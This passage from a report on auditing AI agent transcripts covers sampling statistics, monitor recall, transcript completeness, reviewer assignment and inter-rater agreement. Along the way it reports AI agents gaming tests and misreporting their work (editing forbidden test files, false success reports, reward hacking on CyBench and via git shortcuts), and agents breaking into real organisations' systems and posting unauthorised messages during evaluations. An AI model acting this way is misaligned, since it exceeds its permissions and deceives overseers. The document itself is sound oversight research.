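So about 85% of the time, the sample will contain no bad cases. By the rule of three, that result still allows up to 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts to be bad, or some 2,800 cases, which would put the monitor's recall at only 23%. If the sample contained one bad case, the team would estimate that the monitor had missed 949, more than it caught. No sample of 1,000 can give an estimate close to 150. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one missed case, the team would need to read about 19,000 unflagged transcripts, which would take more than 3,100 hours.

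Lawyers have long used the same check. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones, and software trained on lawyers' decisions often does much of the sorting. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents the software set aside. The share that proves relevant is the elusion rate, which the software company Relativity's *Review validation statistics* describes as the "error rate of the discard pile". The test has become popular partly because it needs less reading than measuring recall from a random sample of the whole collection. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, a professional association for legal document specialists, explains that measuring recall this way becomes very burdensome when relevant documents are rare.

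An elusion rate on its own can look much better than it is. In the monitor example it is 0.016%, but a broken monitor that never flagged anything would have a rate of just 0.1%, because only one transcript in 1,000 is bad. To interpret the rate, a team also needs an estimate of prevalence. For this reason, Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends sampling the whole collection, including documents people have already read. This also gives an estimate of recall, which regulators often request.

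ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out another gap. An estimate of recall based only on the software's discard pile leaves out the relevant documents that people wrongly marked as irrelevant. The same could easily happen in transcript review. If reviewers read all 50,800 flagged transcripts and wrongly dismissed 10% of the real cases, the roughly 50,000 transcripts they cleared would include 85 bad ones. That is one in 590, compared with one in 6,300 among the unflagged transcripts. Rereading some of the cleared transcripts would then find a missed case about eleven times as often as reading unflagged ones, although a thorough check should cover both.

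Elusion tests can be applied to transcripts with little change, but they need a different standard of success. A legal search can be good enough even if it misses some relevant documents, whereas one missed act of sabotage could be serious. The tests are therefore better suited to fairly common faults, such as false reports of success, than to very rare misconduct.

A monitor's recall is also hard to measure directly. According to Mohl and colleagues, about 100 confirmed bad cases are enough to estimate a recall of 85% to within 8.5 points. To find that many, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 random transcripts at a prevalence of 10%, or 100,000 at the example's prevalence of one in 1,000. Even by deliberately picking flagged transcripts, Mohl and colleagues confirmed at most 62 cases of any one flaw in their final test. Their reviewers could also see the monitors' output while grading,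 which may have made the monitors look better than they were.

### How Pinterest measures harmful content

Social media companies have to estimate how often people see content that breaks the rules, even though violations are rare and labelling is expensive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The researchers found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. Some users, for instance, don't report banned material because they were looking for it.

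Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content. Each day the system draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the platform's safety models. It then weights each item by the inverse of that chance, as described above. The risk score affects only an item's chance of selection, not its label, so if the score becomes less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. New items without a score get a typical one so that they can still be selected.

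For the same number of labels, sampling with the risk score produced 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, multiplying each item's chance of selection by the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. But multiplying by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because some items had a tiny chance of selection and a very large weight. Meta has also released software for this kind of sampling.

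An AI model labels most of Pinterest's sample, and people check a random part of it. When violations are rare, the model's false positives matter far more than its misses. With true prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the measured prevalence *m* is

*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. About half of the apparent violations are false. A standard correction solves the equation for *p*:

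*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This works only if the team knows *f* very accurately. The monitor in the earlier example flags 5.08% of all transcripts, and with the right values for *r* and *f* the formula gives the true prevalence of 0.1%. If the team believed the false positive rate was 4.9% instead of 5%, it would get 0.22%, more than double the truth. A company therefore cannot estimate how often its agents misbehave just by counting a monitor's flags, and needs people to check a sample of them.

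Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each kind of violation, enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. It keeps the actual prevalence confidential. The sampling method would work for transcripts, but an agent's transcript takes much longer to judge than an image, and serious misconduct by agents is probably much rarer than ordinary rule-breaking on a platform. A company would also need a substitute for views. For example, it could weight each run by how much damage the agent could have done with the access it had.

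### Transcripts missing from the list

These calculations apply only to the sampling frame, which is the list of transcripts the team samples or searches. The team cannot select a transcript that is missing from this list.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, which made up three separate incidents, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting the review.

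The list was incomplete because a search by AI agents had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on this search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It discovered the missing runs in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. The incident was not in the original 141,006 runs, so rereading them more carefully could not have revealed it.

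Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to hacking, from training environments, and from agents started by other agents. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

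A wide search was the right approach because the four incidents involved just seven runs. A random sample would have needed about a third of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs. The wider search also depended less on beliefs about which tests had internet access. Those beliefs had already been wrong once, when neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew that the connection was open.

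Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search would catch others. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and the people who designed the search already knew what those four incidents looked like. Even a list of 481 million cannot include runs that nobody logged, and Anthropic's account does not cover the attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute saw in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

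METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included a more direct test for missing transcripts. The three investigators, one of them from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They also had a separate record of the messages that agents had posted on their shared board. If no transcripts were missing, the investigators should have been able to trace each message to the agent that wrote it.

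The investigators picked 100 messages at random and used AI agents to try to trace them to the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agents traced only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, but even six out of fifteen would be extremely unlikely if the transcripts were nearly complete. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some failed searches, METR estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

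OpenAI responded by building a new set with a simpler rule: include every run from the test in the relevant week whose text mentioned the board's location. This added 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then repeated the tracing check with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six to a likely author, and could not explain one. The fuller set also let them follow the agents' large joint projects from start to finish and discover the falsified entries mentioned earlier, which they had not found before.

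The test started from messages on one board, so it could not reveal agents that communicated only by other routes. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the same software system, but METR did not check this figure closely. METR had a transcript for nearly every agent that posted on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so it believes that it saw only a little over 90% of the activity there.

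Most review teams will not have a message board to compare with their transcripts, but they may have other independent records, such as server logs or bills for computing time. A team could draw 100 entries at random from one of these and look for the matching transcripts, which would take little effort compared with the review itself. If 20 entries had no transcript, the team would know that its list of transcripts was badly incomplete before anyone spent weeks reading.

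## How should the reading be divided among reviewers?

The simplest way to divide the reading is to assign whole transcripts to reviewers at random. A team can also assign related transcripts to the same reviewer, split long transcripts into segments, give each reviewer one question to answer about every transcript, or match transcripts to reviewers' expertise. The choice affects what reviewers can notice, and some methods require much more reading.

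In the table, one pass means that the team reads every transcript once.

| Each reviewer receives | Total reading |
|---|---|
| Unrelated whole transcripts | One pass |
| Related whole transcripts | One pass, plus the sorting |
| One of five segments of a long transcript | One pass without the earlier segments, three passes with them |
| One of four questions, for every transcript | Up to four passes |
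| Transcripts in the reviewer's own field | One pass, plus a second reader where fields overlap |

### Dealing out whole transcripts at random

Assigning transcripts at random is easy, gives reviewers similar workloads, and makes their flag rates comparable. If one person flags 8% of a large random queue and a colleague flags 2% of another, the difference probably comes from the reviewers rather than the transcripts. Because each reviewer sees the whole run, whoever reads the billing run described earlier sees both the ban on changing test files and the change itself.

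The three experts in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* first divided the failed runs equally. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own judgements, and all three then discussed those cases. This takes little extra effort and corrects for assigning a transcript to the wrong person, as long as that person realises they are unsure.

Assigning transcripts to reviewers at random works badly when the evidence is spread over several transcripts. Suppose an agent makes the same small, unauthorised change in six projects. Each change looks like a slip, and only the repetition is suspicious. If the transcripts are divided at random among 20 reviewers, the team may read all six without any one reviewer seeing the repetition.

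Each transcript can go to any of the 20 people, so there are 20⁶ = 64,000,000 equally likely ways to deal the six. In 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 = 27,907,200 of these, every transcript goes to a different person. The chance that someone receives two or more is therefore

1 − 27,907,200 / 64,000,000 ≈ 56%.

For three or more, it is easiest to count the deals in which nobody gets more than two. If *k* people get two transcripts each, and the remaining transcripts go to different people, the number of deals is

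C(20, *k*) × C(20 − *k*, 6 − 2*k*) × 6! / 2ᵏ,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*.

| People who get two | Number of deals |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 27,907,200 |
| 1 | 27,907,200 |
| 2 | 5,232,600 |
| 3 | 102,600 |
| Total | 61,149,600 |

If transcripts are assigned at random, the chance that someone receives three or more of the six is about 4.5%, and the chance that one person receives all six is 1 in 3.2 million. Giving everyone exactly 100 transcripts hardly changes these results.

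The 56% is also less encouraging than it looks, because someone who sees the same odd change twice among 100 transcripts, perhaps days apart, could easily fail to connect the two. Reviewers might connect them by talking to each other, but only if they thought a minor slip was worth mentioning.

### Grouping related transcripts

If the team sorts the transcripts by a feature that the six share, such as the agent that produced them, it can give all six to one person. Large teams often have several people draw from a shared queue instead, which helps less. If five people draw from the queue at random, someone will get at least two of the six, but the chance that anyone gets three or more is only 48%.

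*Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic found coordinated abuse using a system of the same name, which groups chatbot conversations by meaning. One large group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were coordinating abuse, and Anthropic removed them. In another group, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were coordinated. A reviewer who had seen only one of the conversations would probably have judged it less severely.

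Grouping traces by user can settle cases that are ambiguous when read one at a time. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the pattern of requests can show which. In their system, an AI model summarises each interaction and then writes a report on all of the user's activity, citing representative examples. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to describe a violation, opens the cited examples and a random sample of the user's other requests. The random sample makes sense because the cited examples are the most likely to support the report.

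Groups are also useful for comparing agents. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) overlaid the runs of one model, MiniMax M2.5, on those of other models and looked for clusters that only MiniMax produced. They found that MiniMax was using a suspicious set of operations in git, a program that tracks versions of code, to bypass the task entirely. Its score dropped significantly after they closed the loophole. A reviewer who read only MiniMax's runs might also have found the shortcut, but couldn't have known that other models didn't use it.

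Failures can be systematic without being deliberate. Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, in *Insights Generator*, point out that a single trace cannot show what an agent does systematically. OpenAI gives the example of a specialist agent that misses the same signal in many runs. Monitors also make systematic mistakes. *Clio* reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed translations of explicit text and often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. If one reviewer gets all the conversations with the same kind of mistake, they can see what to fix in the monitor instead of only correcting a single label.

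*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein et al., 2026) addresses violations that become visible only when someone analyses several transcripts together. Its tool, Meerkat, clusters similar transcripts. An AI agent then searches for a violation described in ordinary language, concentrating on the parts of the collection that look likely to contain it. In tests on misuse by users, misaligned behaviour by agents, and agents that gamed their tasks, Meerkat detected significantly more violations than the monitors it was compared with. It also uncovered widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, it found nearly four times as many cases of reward hacking as earlier audits had.

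Reward hacking is often visible within a single transcript, so the CyBench result may come more from efficient searching than from comparing transcripts. The misuse results are more relevant to the six related transcripts. But in Meerkat an AI agent does the reading, and the same grouping might help human reviewers more or less than it helps the agent.

Grouping works only if the team chooses the right feature. If the six transcripts come from six different users and the team groups by user, they are scattered again, and the chance that anyone gets three of them is back to about 4.5%. Grouping by task may hide a pattern that runs across tasks, and grouping by time may split one that develops slowly. Clustering by meaning avoids choosing a feature in advance, but it needs many similar examples. *Clio* states that its system is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and six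 transcripts among millions might not form a cluster either.

The other weakness of grouping is that one reviewer's mistake can affect every transcript in a group. Suppose each of the six transcripts contains a violation that a reviewer has a 60% chance of recognising. If six people read one each and judge independently, the chance that at least one recognises it is 1 − 0.4⁶, or 99.6%. If one person reads all six and either recognises the violation every time or never does, the chance is only 60%. Random dealing is therefore better for violations that are clear from a single transcript, while grouping is better for patterns across several.

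### Cutting one long transcript into segments

When a transcript is too long for one person to read closely, each reviewer could read a part. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed system for doing this with reasoning traces. The system is meant to let outsiders check a company's traces without any of them seeing a whole trace, because a whole trace could reveal how the company's model works.

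An AI model first sorts the text of a trace into five levels: the goal, the strategy, the tactics, the individual steps, and single operations such as calculations. It divides each level into segments, records which segments depend on which others, and assigns each segment to a computer program, an AI model or a person. In one worked example, a maths problem became 14 segments. Programs were the main checkers for 12, an AI model for one, and a person for the one that stated the problem. Several checkers can vote on a segment without seeing each other's votes, and the system combines the results.

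Huang and colleagues calculate how reliable the votes would be under certain assumptions. In their main illustration, programs never make mistakes, AI models are wrong 5% of the time, honest people are wrong 30% of the time, and 10% of the people are malicious and always vote incorrectly. A randomly chosen person then votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If five people vote on a segment and a simple majority decides, the chance of a correct result is

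C(5, 3)(0.63)³(0.37)² + C(5, 4)(0.63)⁴(0.37) + (0.63)⁵ ≈ 73%.

The predicted reliability for a whole trace is much higher, above 99.99% for some settings, because an audit counts as successful when a large enough weighted share of the segments is judged correctly. That standard is unsuitable for finding misconduct. An audit that judges 13 of 14 segments correctly may well pass the threshold even if it misses the only segment with a violation.

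The calculation also treats the votes as independent. If the cut removes a fact that everyone needs, all five people are likely to make the same mistake, and adding more voters won't help.

In the billing run, for example, a reviewer who received only steps 6 and 7 would see a reason for changing the test and then the change itself, but not the ban in step 1. A reviewer who received only step 9 could not tell that the agent's report was false.

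Huang and colleagues partly address this problem. Their form for human reviewers shows the original problem, the earlier steps that the segment depends on, the segment itself, and what follows from it. The form would work for the billing run if the AI model had linked step 7 to step 1. But if the model had linked step 7 only to step 6, the reviewer would have no sign that step 1 was missing. The form also labels the earlier steps as verified, which discourages the reviewer from questioning them.

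Cutting up a transcript can introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to work out how long a construction company would have taken to dig a tunnel with its old equipment. The original trace correctly answers 180 days. The AI model that cut up the trace changed a fraction in the middle of the calculation, and the answer in the final segments is about 365 days. The model still stated in its quality check that the text of every segment was "preserved unchanged". Reviewers of those segments would be checking a calculation that the original model didn't write. A team that cuts up transcripts should therefore use exact excerpts and let reviewers open the full record.

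The tests provide little evidence about agent transcripts. On 200 annotated reasoning traces, the system's accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of AI models and 67.7% for the best single model. Only one test included people, and it used 15 doctoral students in computer science and ten school-level maths problems. Results were measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. People auditing without the system scored 0.77, and the full system, with people, AI models and programs, scored 0.89. Versions that cut the traces at random or at fixed lengths scored only 0.40, which the paper presents as evidence for careful cutting. But those versions used an AI model, which scored only 0.50 when it read the whole traces. With ten problems, the difference between 0.40 and 0.50 could easily be chance.

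*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* more directly compares reading a whole record with reading it piece by piece, though again with an AI reader. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to find the decisive error in runs where several agents worked together. The model named the responsible agent in 51% to 55% of runs when it was given the whole log, but in only 26% to 35% when it went through the log one step at a time. It found the exact step of the error more often when it went step by step (7% to 26% of runs) than when it had the whole log (4% to 14%). Newer models would presumably do better at both tasks.

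Combining the two methods gave the best results on the harder logs. The model read the whole log to identify the responsible agent, then examined only that agent's steps one at a time. This raised its success at finding the exact step to 12%, from 8% for the step-by-step method alone. The step-by-step method used about five times as many tokens as a single reading of the whole log, and the combination used almost nine times as many. Human reviewers could likewise skim the whole transcript before deciding which part to read closely.

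Human reviewers face a similar cost if they need the earlier context. Suppose that a team cuts a transcript into *k* equal segments, and each person reads everything up to the end of their own segment. The total reading is

(1 + 2 + … + *k*) / *k* = (*k* + 1) / 2 passes.

Splitting a transcript among reviewers saves time only if they can safely skip most of what came before their own segment. If a transcript is cut into five equal segments and each reviewer also has to read everything before theirs, the team reads the equivalent of three full transcripts. It also finishes no sooner, because the reviewer with the last segment has to read the whole transcript. Splitting makes most sense when a long run consists of nearly separate jobs, such as when an agent handles 50 unrelated support tickets in one session. Even then, every reviewer needs the original instructions.

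### Giving each reviewer one question

A team can also have each reviewer look for something different. In the billing run, one person could check for changes to forbidden files and another for false reports. Someone who makes the same check hundreds of times is likely to get faster and apply a consistent standard, which helps when the team wants to estimate how common a behaviour is.

In the worst case, four questions require four readings of every transcript. There is less to read if a question concerns only part of the record. A reviewer checking for forbidden edits can go straight to the instructions and the list of changed files, but a reviewer looking for deception may have to read nearly everything.

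This method is weakest on behaviour that nobody anticipated. Reviewers may also miss connections between their questions. One reviewer might consider the changed test a misunderstanding and another might consider the false report careless wording, when the two together look more like an attempt to hide a failure.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents an automated version called AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses them to evaluate its traces. A team could write its reviewers' questions the same way. In the billing run, the developer's instruction would become the question "Did the agent change any test files?", which a reviewer asked only a general question about misconduct might not think of.

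The best evidence on human readers comes from software inspection, in which several people read a document to find its defects. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), 48 graduate students in teams of three inspected descriptions of what a program should do. Some teams used a general checklist or no set method. In the others, each member followed instructions for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. These teams found roughly 35% more faults, and their members were no worse at noticing faults outside their assigned class.

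*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) repeated the experiment with the original materials and found no evidence that assigning fault classes to reviewers helped.

In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the role of someone who will use the document, such as a designer, a tester or a customer. The tester, for example, drafts test cases while reading and notices where the document is too vague to test. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) tried this with professional developers at a NASA centre. Teams that used the roles covered significantly more of the defects than teams that read in their usual way. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (2001) compared role-based and checklist reading of program code with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom.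 Pairs with different roles found more defects than pairs with a checklist, and spent less effort per defect.

These results don't show that the roles themselves made the difference, because having a task while reading could help even if everyone had the same task. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested this by assigning 30 students to three roles, ten to each. The three groups found defects at similar rates and did not differ significantly in which defects they found. If that is typical, three readers with different roles would find about as much as three readers who share a role.

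The evidence is therefore mixed, and the inspected documents were much shorter than most agent transcripts. Assigning questions may help more with transcripts, because it lets reviewers skip material that inspectors would have read anyway. But it may not catch more problems, so saving time and labelling consistently are better reasons to do it. At least one reader should have no assigned question, so that they can notice what the list leaves out.

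### Matching transcripts to expertise

Social media companies rarely assign posts to reviewers at random. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Facebook's Ellen Silver explained that the company's software routes each report to a reviewer based on language or type of violation. Severity mainly affects the order in which posts are reviewed. Facebook's parent company, Meta, says it prioritises posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break the rules.

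A routing system can fail if its categories are too broad. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), a report by the consultancy BSR, found that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic posts at a higher rate than Hebrew ones during the violence that month. One likely reason was that Meta routed Arabic posts by language and not by dialect, so some went to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect.

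Transcript reviewers could have the same problem with a queue labelled "coding". Someone who writes web pages may not recognise a dangerous change to a server's access rules. Transcripts are also harder to route than posts because their subject can change partway through. An agent that starts by tidying a spreadsheet may end up looking for passwords, and a system that routes by the original task would send that transcript to a spreadsheet expert.

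Software companies assign code reviews by ownership and familiarity. In its public guidance, Google advises programmers to choose the person who can give the most thorough and correct review, usually an owner of the code. If no one person can cover a change, different people can review different parts. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) studied nine million reviewed changes at Google. Each part of the company's code has listed owners, and one of them must approve any change to it. Someone certified in the style of the change's programming language must also approve it. One person can often give both approvals, and fewer than a quarter of the changes had more than one reviewer.

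Some evidence suggests that familiarity improves reviews. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) analysed 1.5 million review comments at Microsoft and found that reviewers who had previously changed or reviewed a file made useful comments about it more often than those who were new to it. The study measured how useful the comments were, not what share of problems the reviewers caught.

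For agent transcripts, the nearest equivalent of an owner is the person or team that set the agent its task. They know which actions were normal and which files mattered, so they could judge the billing run in a few minutes. But they might be used to the agent's bad habits, or reluctant to report a problem that would delay their own project. Google's rules partly address this by requiring even an owner to have someone else review their changes. A transcript team could let the owner explain the context and have someone outside the project judge the transcript.

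Assigning transcripts by expertise also creates bottlenecks. Suppose that 20 reviewers receive 300 transcripts a day, and 90 concern cybersecurity, which only two reviewers understand. Those two would get 45 transcripts each, or about 20 hours of reading a day at 27 minutes per transcript, while the other 18 would get about 12 each. The team would have to train more reviewers in cybersecurity, or have generalists read those transcripts first and pass on only the difficult ones.

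### Keeping a shared list of oddities

A team could get some of the benefits of a second method without rereading everything. It could assign transcripts at random or by expertise, and ask reviewers to write one line about anything unexpected, even if they judged it harmless. Each line would record the agent, the user, the task, the time and the odd action. One person would then sort the list by each of these in turn and look for repetition. This resembles the method of Sumers and colleagues, except that people write the short summaries.

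If reviewers wrote a line for one transcript in five, a day's 300 transcripts would produce 60 lines, which someone could read in a few minutes. If each reviewer had an independent 70% chance of noting the small change in one of the six related transcripts, the chance that at least three of the six would appear on the list would be about 93%. By comparison, the chance that three would go to the same reviewer if transcripts were assigned at random is 4.5%. The result depends heavily on reviewers noting things that seem trivial. If the chance of noting each change were only 20%, the chance of at least three entries would fall to about 10%.

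## How much do reviewers agree, and how is agreement measured?

Reviewers who read the same transcript can notice the same thing but label it differently. In the billing run described earlier, one reviewer might call the edit to the test file a violation and another might call it maintenance. To learn how often this happens, a team has two or more people label the same transcripts independently and then compares the labels.

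The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of transcripts to which both people give the same label. It flatters the reviewers, because two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each reviewer flags, then

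κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. Researchers often call values above about 0.6 "substantial", but this is only a convention.

### Agreement on rare behaviour

Suppose that two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts, looking for a rare kind of misconduct.

| | B flags | B clears | Total |
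|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A clears | 10 | 975 | 985 |
| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 transcripts, or 98%. But each of them clears 98.5% of the transcripts, so chance alone would make them agree on nearly as many:

*p*ₑ = 0.015² + 0.985² = 0.97045

κ = (0.98 − 0.97045) / (1 − 0.97045) ≈ 0.32.

If the misconduct were common, and the reviewers flagged the same 490 transcripts, cleared the same 490 others and disagreed about 20, raw agreement would still be 98%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.96.

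Some statisticians consider this a flaw in kappa, since reviewers get little credit for correctly agreeing that something rare is absent. One alternative is prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which assumes that chance agreement is always 50% and so equals 2*p*ₒ − 1 for a yes-or-no label. Another is Gwet's AC1, which sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of transcripts that the reviewers flag. AC1 therefore subtracts almost nothing for chance agreement when flags are rare.

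A team searching for misconduct probably cares more about positive agreement, which is the chance that when one reviewer flags a transcript, the other does too. In the table above, it is 2 × 5 / (15 + 15), or 33%. The next table compares the measures and adds a case in which the reviewers never flag the same transcript.

| Both flag | Each flags alone | Both clear | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement |
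|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 490 | 10 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 975 | 98% | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 33% |
| 0 | 10 | 980 | 98% | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0% |

PABAK and AC1 are nearly the same in all three rows, even though the reviewers in the last row have no flags in common. Both statistics are reasonable measures of whether reviewers can recognise harmless transcripts, but poor measures of whether they can find the bad ones. Publishing the four counts is best, because readers can calculate any of these figures from them.

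*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examines conversations between people and a chatbot that helped them think about their careers. Two coders marked whether each of 100 chatbot turns challenged the person's plans. Kappa was 0.34 and PABAK was 0.86. These figures fit only one set of counts: the coders agreed on 93 turns, including two that both flagged, and one coder alone flagged the other seven. Positive agreement was therefore about 36%, which PABAK does not show.

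### Measures for larger teams

Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of reviewers per transcript, and they need not be the same people each time. For each transcript, it uses the share of reviewer pairs who agree. If five of seven reviewers flag a transcript and two clear it, 10 pairs agree to flag it and one pair agrees to clear it, so 11 of the 21 pairs agree, or 52%. The average of this share over all transcripts replaces *p*ₒ. For *p*ₑ, the formula squares each label's overall share and adds the results.

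Krippendorff's alpha also works when the number of readers varies, as it usually does in a working team. It compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ that chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), for example, four reviewers judged 350 AI answers, with two reviewers for each of 300 answers and one for each of the other 50. Alpha would use only the 300, because measuring agreement requires at least two labels per answer. It can also give larger disagreements more weight, so that a split between low and high severity counts more than one between low and medium.

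### Measured agreement on AI transcripts

Published figures for reviewer agreement range from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. The lowest come from *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could persuade, deceive or coerce other agents. An AI scorer labelled the transcripts, and 247 people hired online checked its labels on 300 of them. The highest figure comes from *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which two people judged whether web agents had earned their successes or been lucky. In *TRACE BENCH* (2026), a test of role-playing chatbots, seven people decided whether a chatbot had kept to particular points in its character description. The table also includes Zhan and colleagues' audit of web-research agents, described earlier.

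| Judgement | Readers | Material with more than one reader | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Smith and colleagues: is the AI scorer's finding correct? | Two paid annotators | 397 answers about findings, from 53 transcripts | 0.14 |
| Smith and colleagues: did the agent persuade, threaten, refuse or change its proposal? | Two paid annotators | 198 answers, from 53 transcripts | 0.27 |
| Nepal and colleagues: which of nine things does this chatbot turn do? | Two coders | 100 turns | 0.34–0.90 |
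| *TRACE BENCH*: did the chatbot satisfy this requirement? | Seven annotators | 600 checklist items | 0.73 (Fleiss) |
| Zhan and colleagues: is this action or claim sound? | Two trained annotators | About 8,800 units, from 20 transcripts | 0.83 |
| Song and colleagues: was this success genuine? | Two annotators | 200 transcripts | 0.95 |

None of these studies set out to explain the differences in agreement, so the reasons given here are interpretation. The definition of the label seems to matter a lot. When Nepal and colleagues had the same two coders read the same turns, kappa was 0.90 for open questions but 0.34 for challenges. An open question is easy to recognise, but to label a challenge, a coder must decide whether a doubt came from the chatbot or the person. Challenges were also rare, which lowered their kappa. Among the questions Smith and colleagues asked, kappa was 0.39 for threats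 and 0.08 for refusals.

Reviewers probably also agree more when they judge smaller units. Zhan and colleagues' annotators judged one action or claim at a time, while Smith and colleagues' annotators spent 10 to 40 minutes on a conversation. But small units don't guarantee agreement, since the 0.14 comes from judgements about short quotations. Annotators accepted most of the scorer's findings, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. On the scorer's claims that an agent had stated something false, two annotators agreed 77% of the time, but kappa was 0.01.

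Training is another likely reason. Smith and colleagues gave newcomers written guidance and a short tour of the software. *TRACE BENCH* credits seven team members with human evaluation, so its annotators probably knew the project well. But experts can disagree too. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented values in long transcripts of agents working together, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.40. The paper attributes the disagreement to their different thresholds for what counts as invented.

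Kappa also depends on which traces are sampled. Song and colleagues chose a sample in which an AI judge had flagged half the traces as lucky, compared with 412 of 7,937 (5%) in the full pool. A balanced sample usually raises kappa, but it may not have done so here. All five disagreements were in the flagged half, so reweighting the sample to match the pool would give a kappa of about 0.98. Reviewers agreed on all 100 unflagged traces, but by the rule of three, the true disagreement rate for unflagged traces could be as high as 3%, which would bring the pool's kappa closer to 0.8.

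Readers should also check that both reviewers were people. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 for its labels of agent failures, and states that these measure agreement between a person and an AI model.

### Agreement in law and content moderation

Professional reviewers in other fields also often disagree. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), two review teams judged the same 5,000 documents from a government inquiry into a merger. The teams agreed on about 70% of the documents, with a kappa of roughly 0.24. Of the documents that at least one team marked as relevant, both teams marked only 28%.

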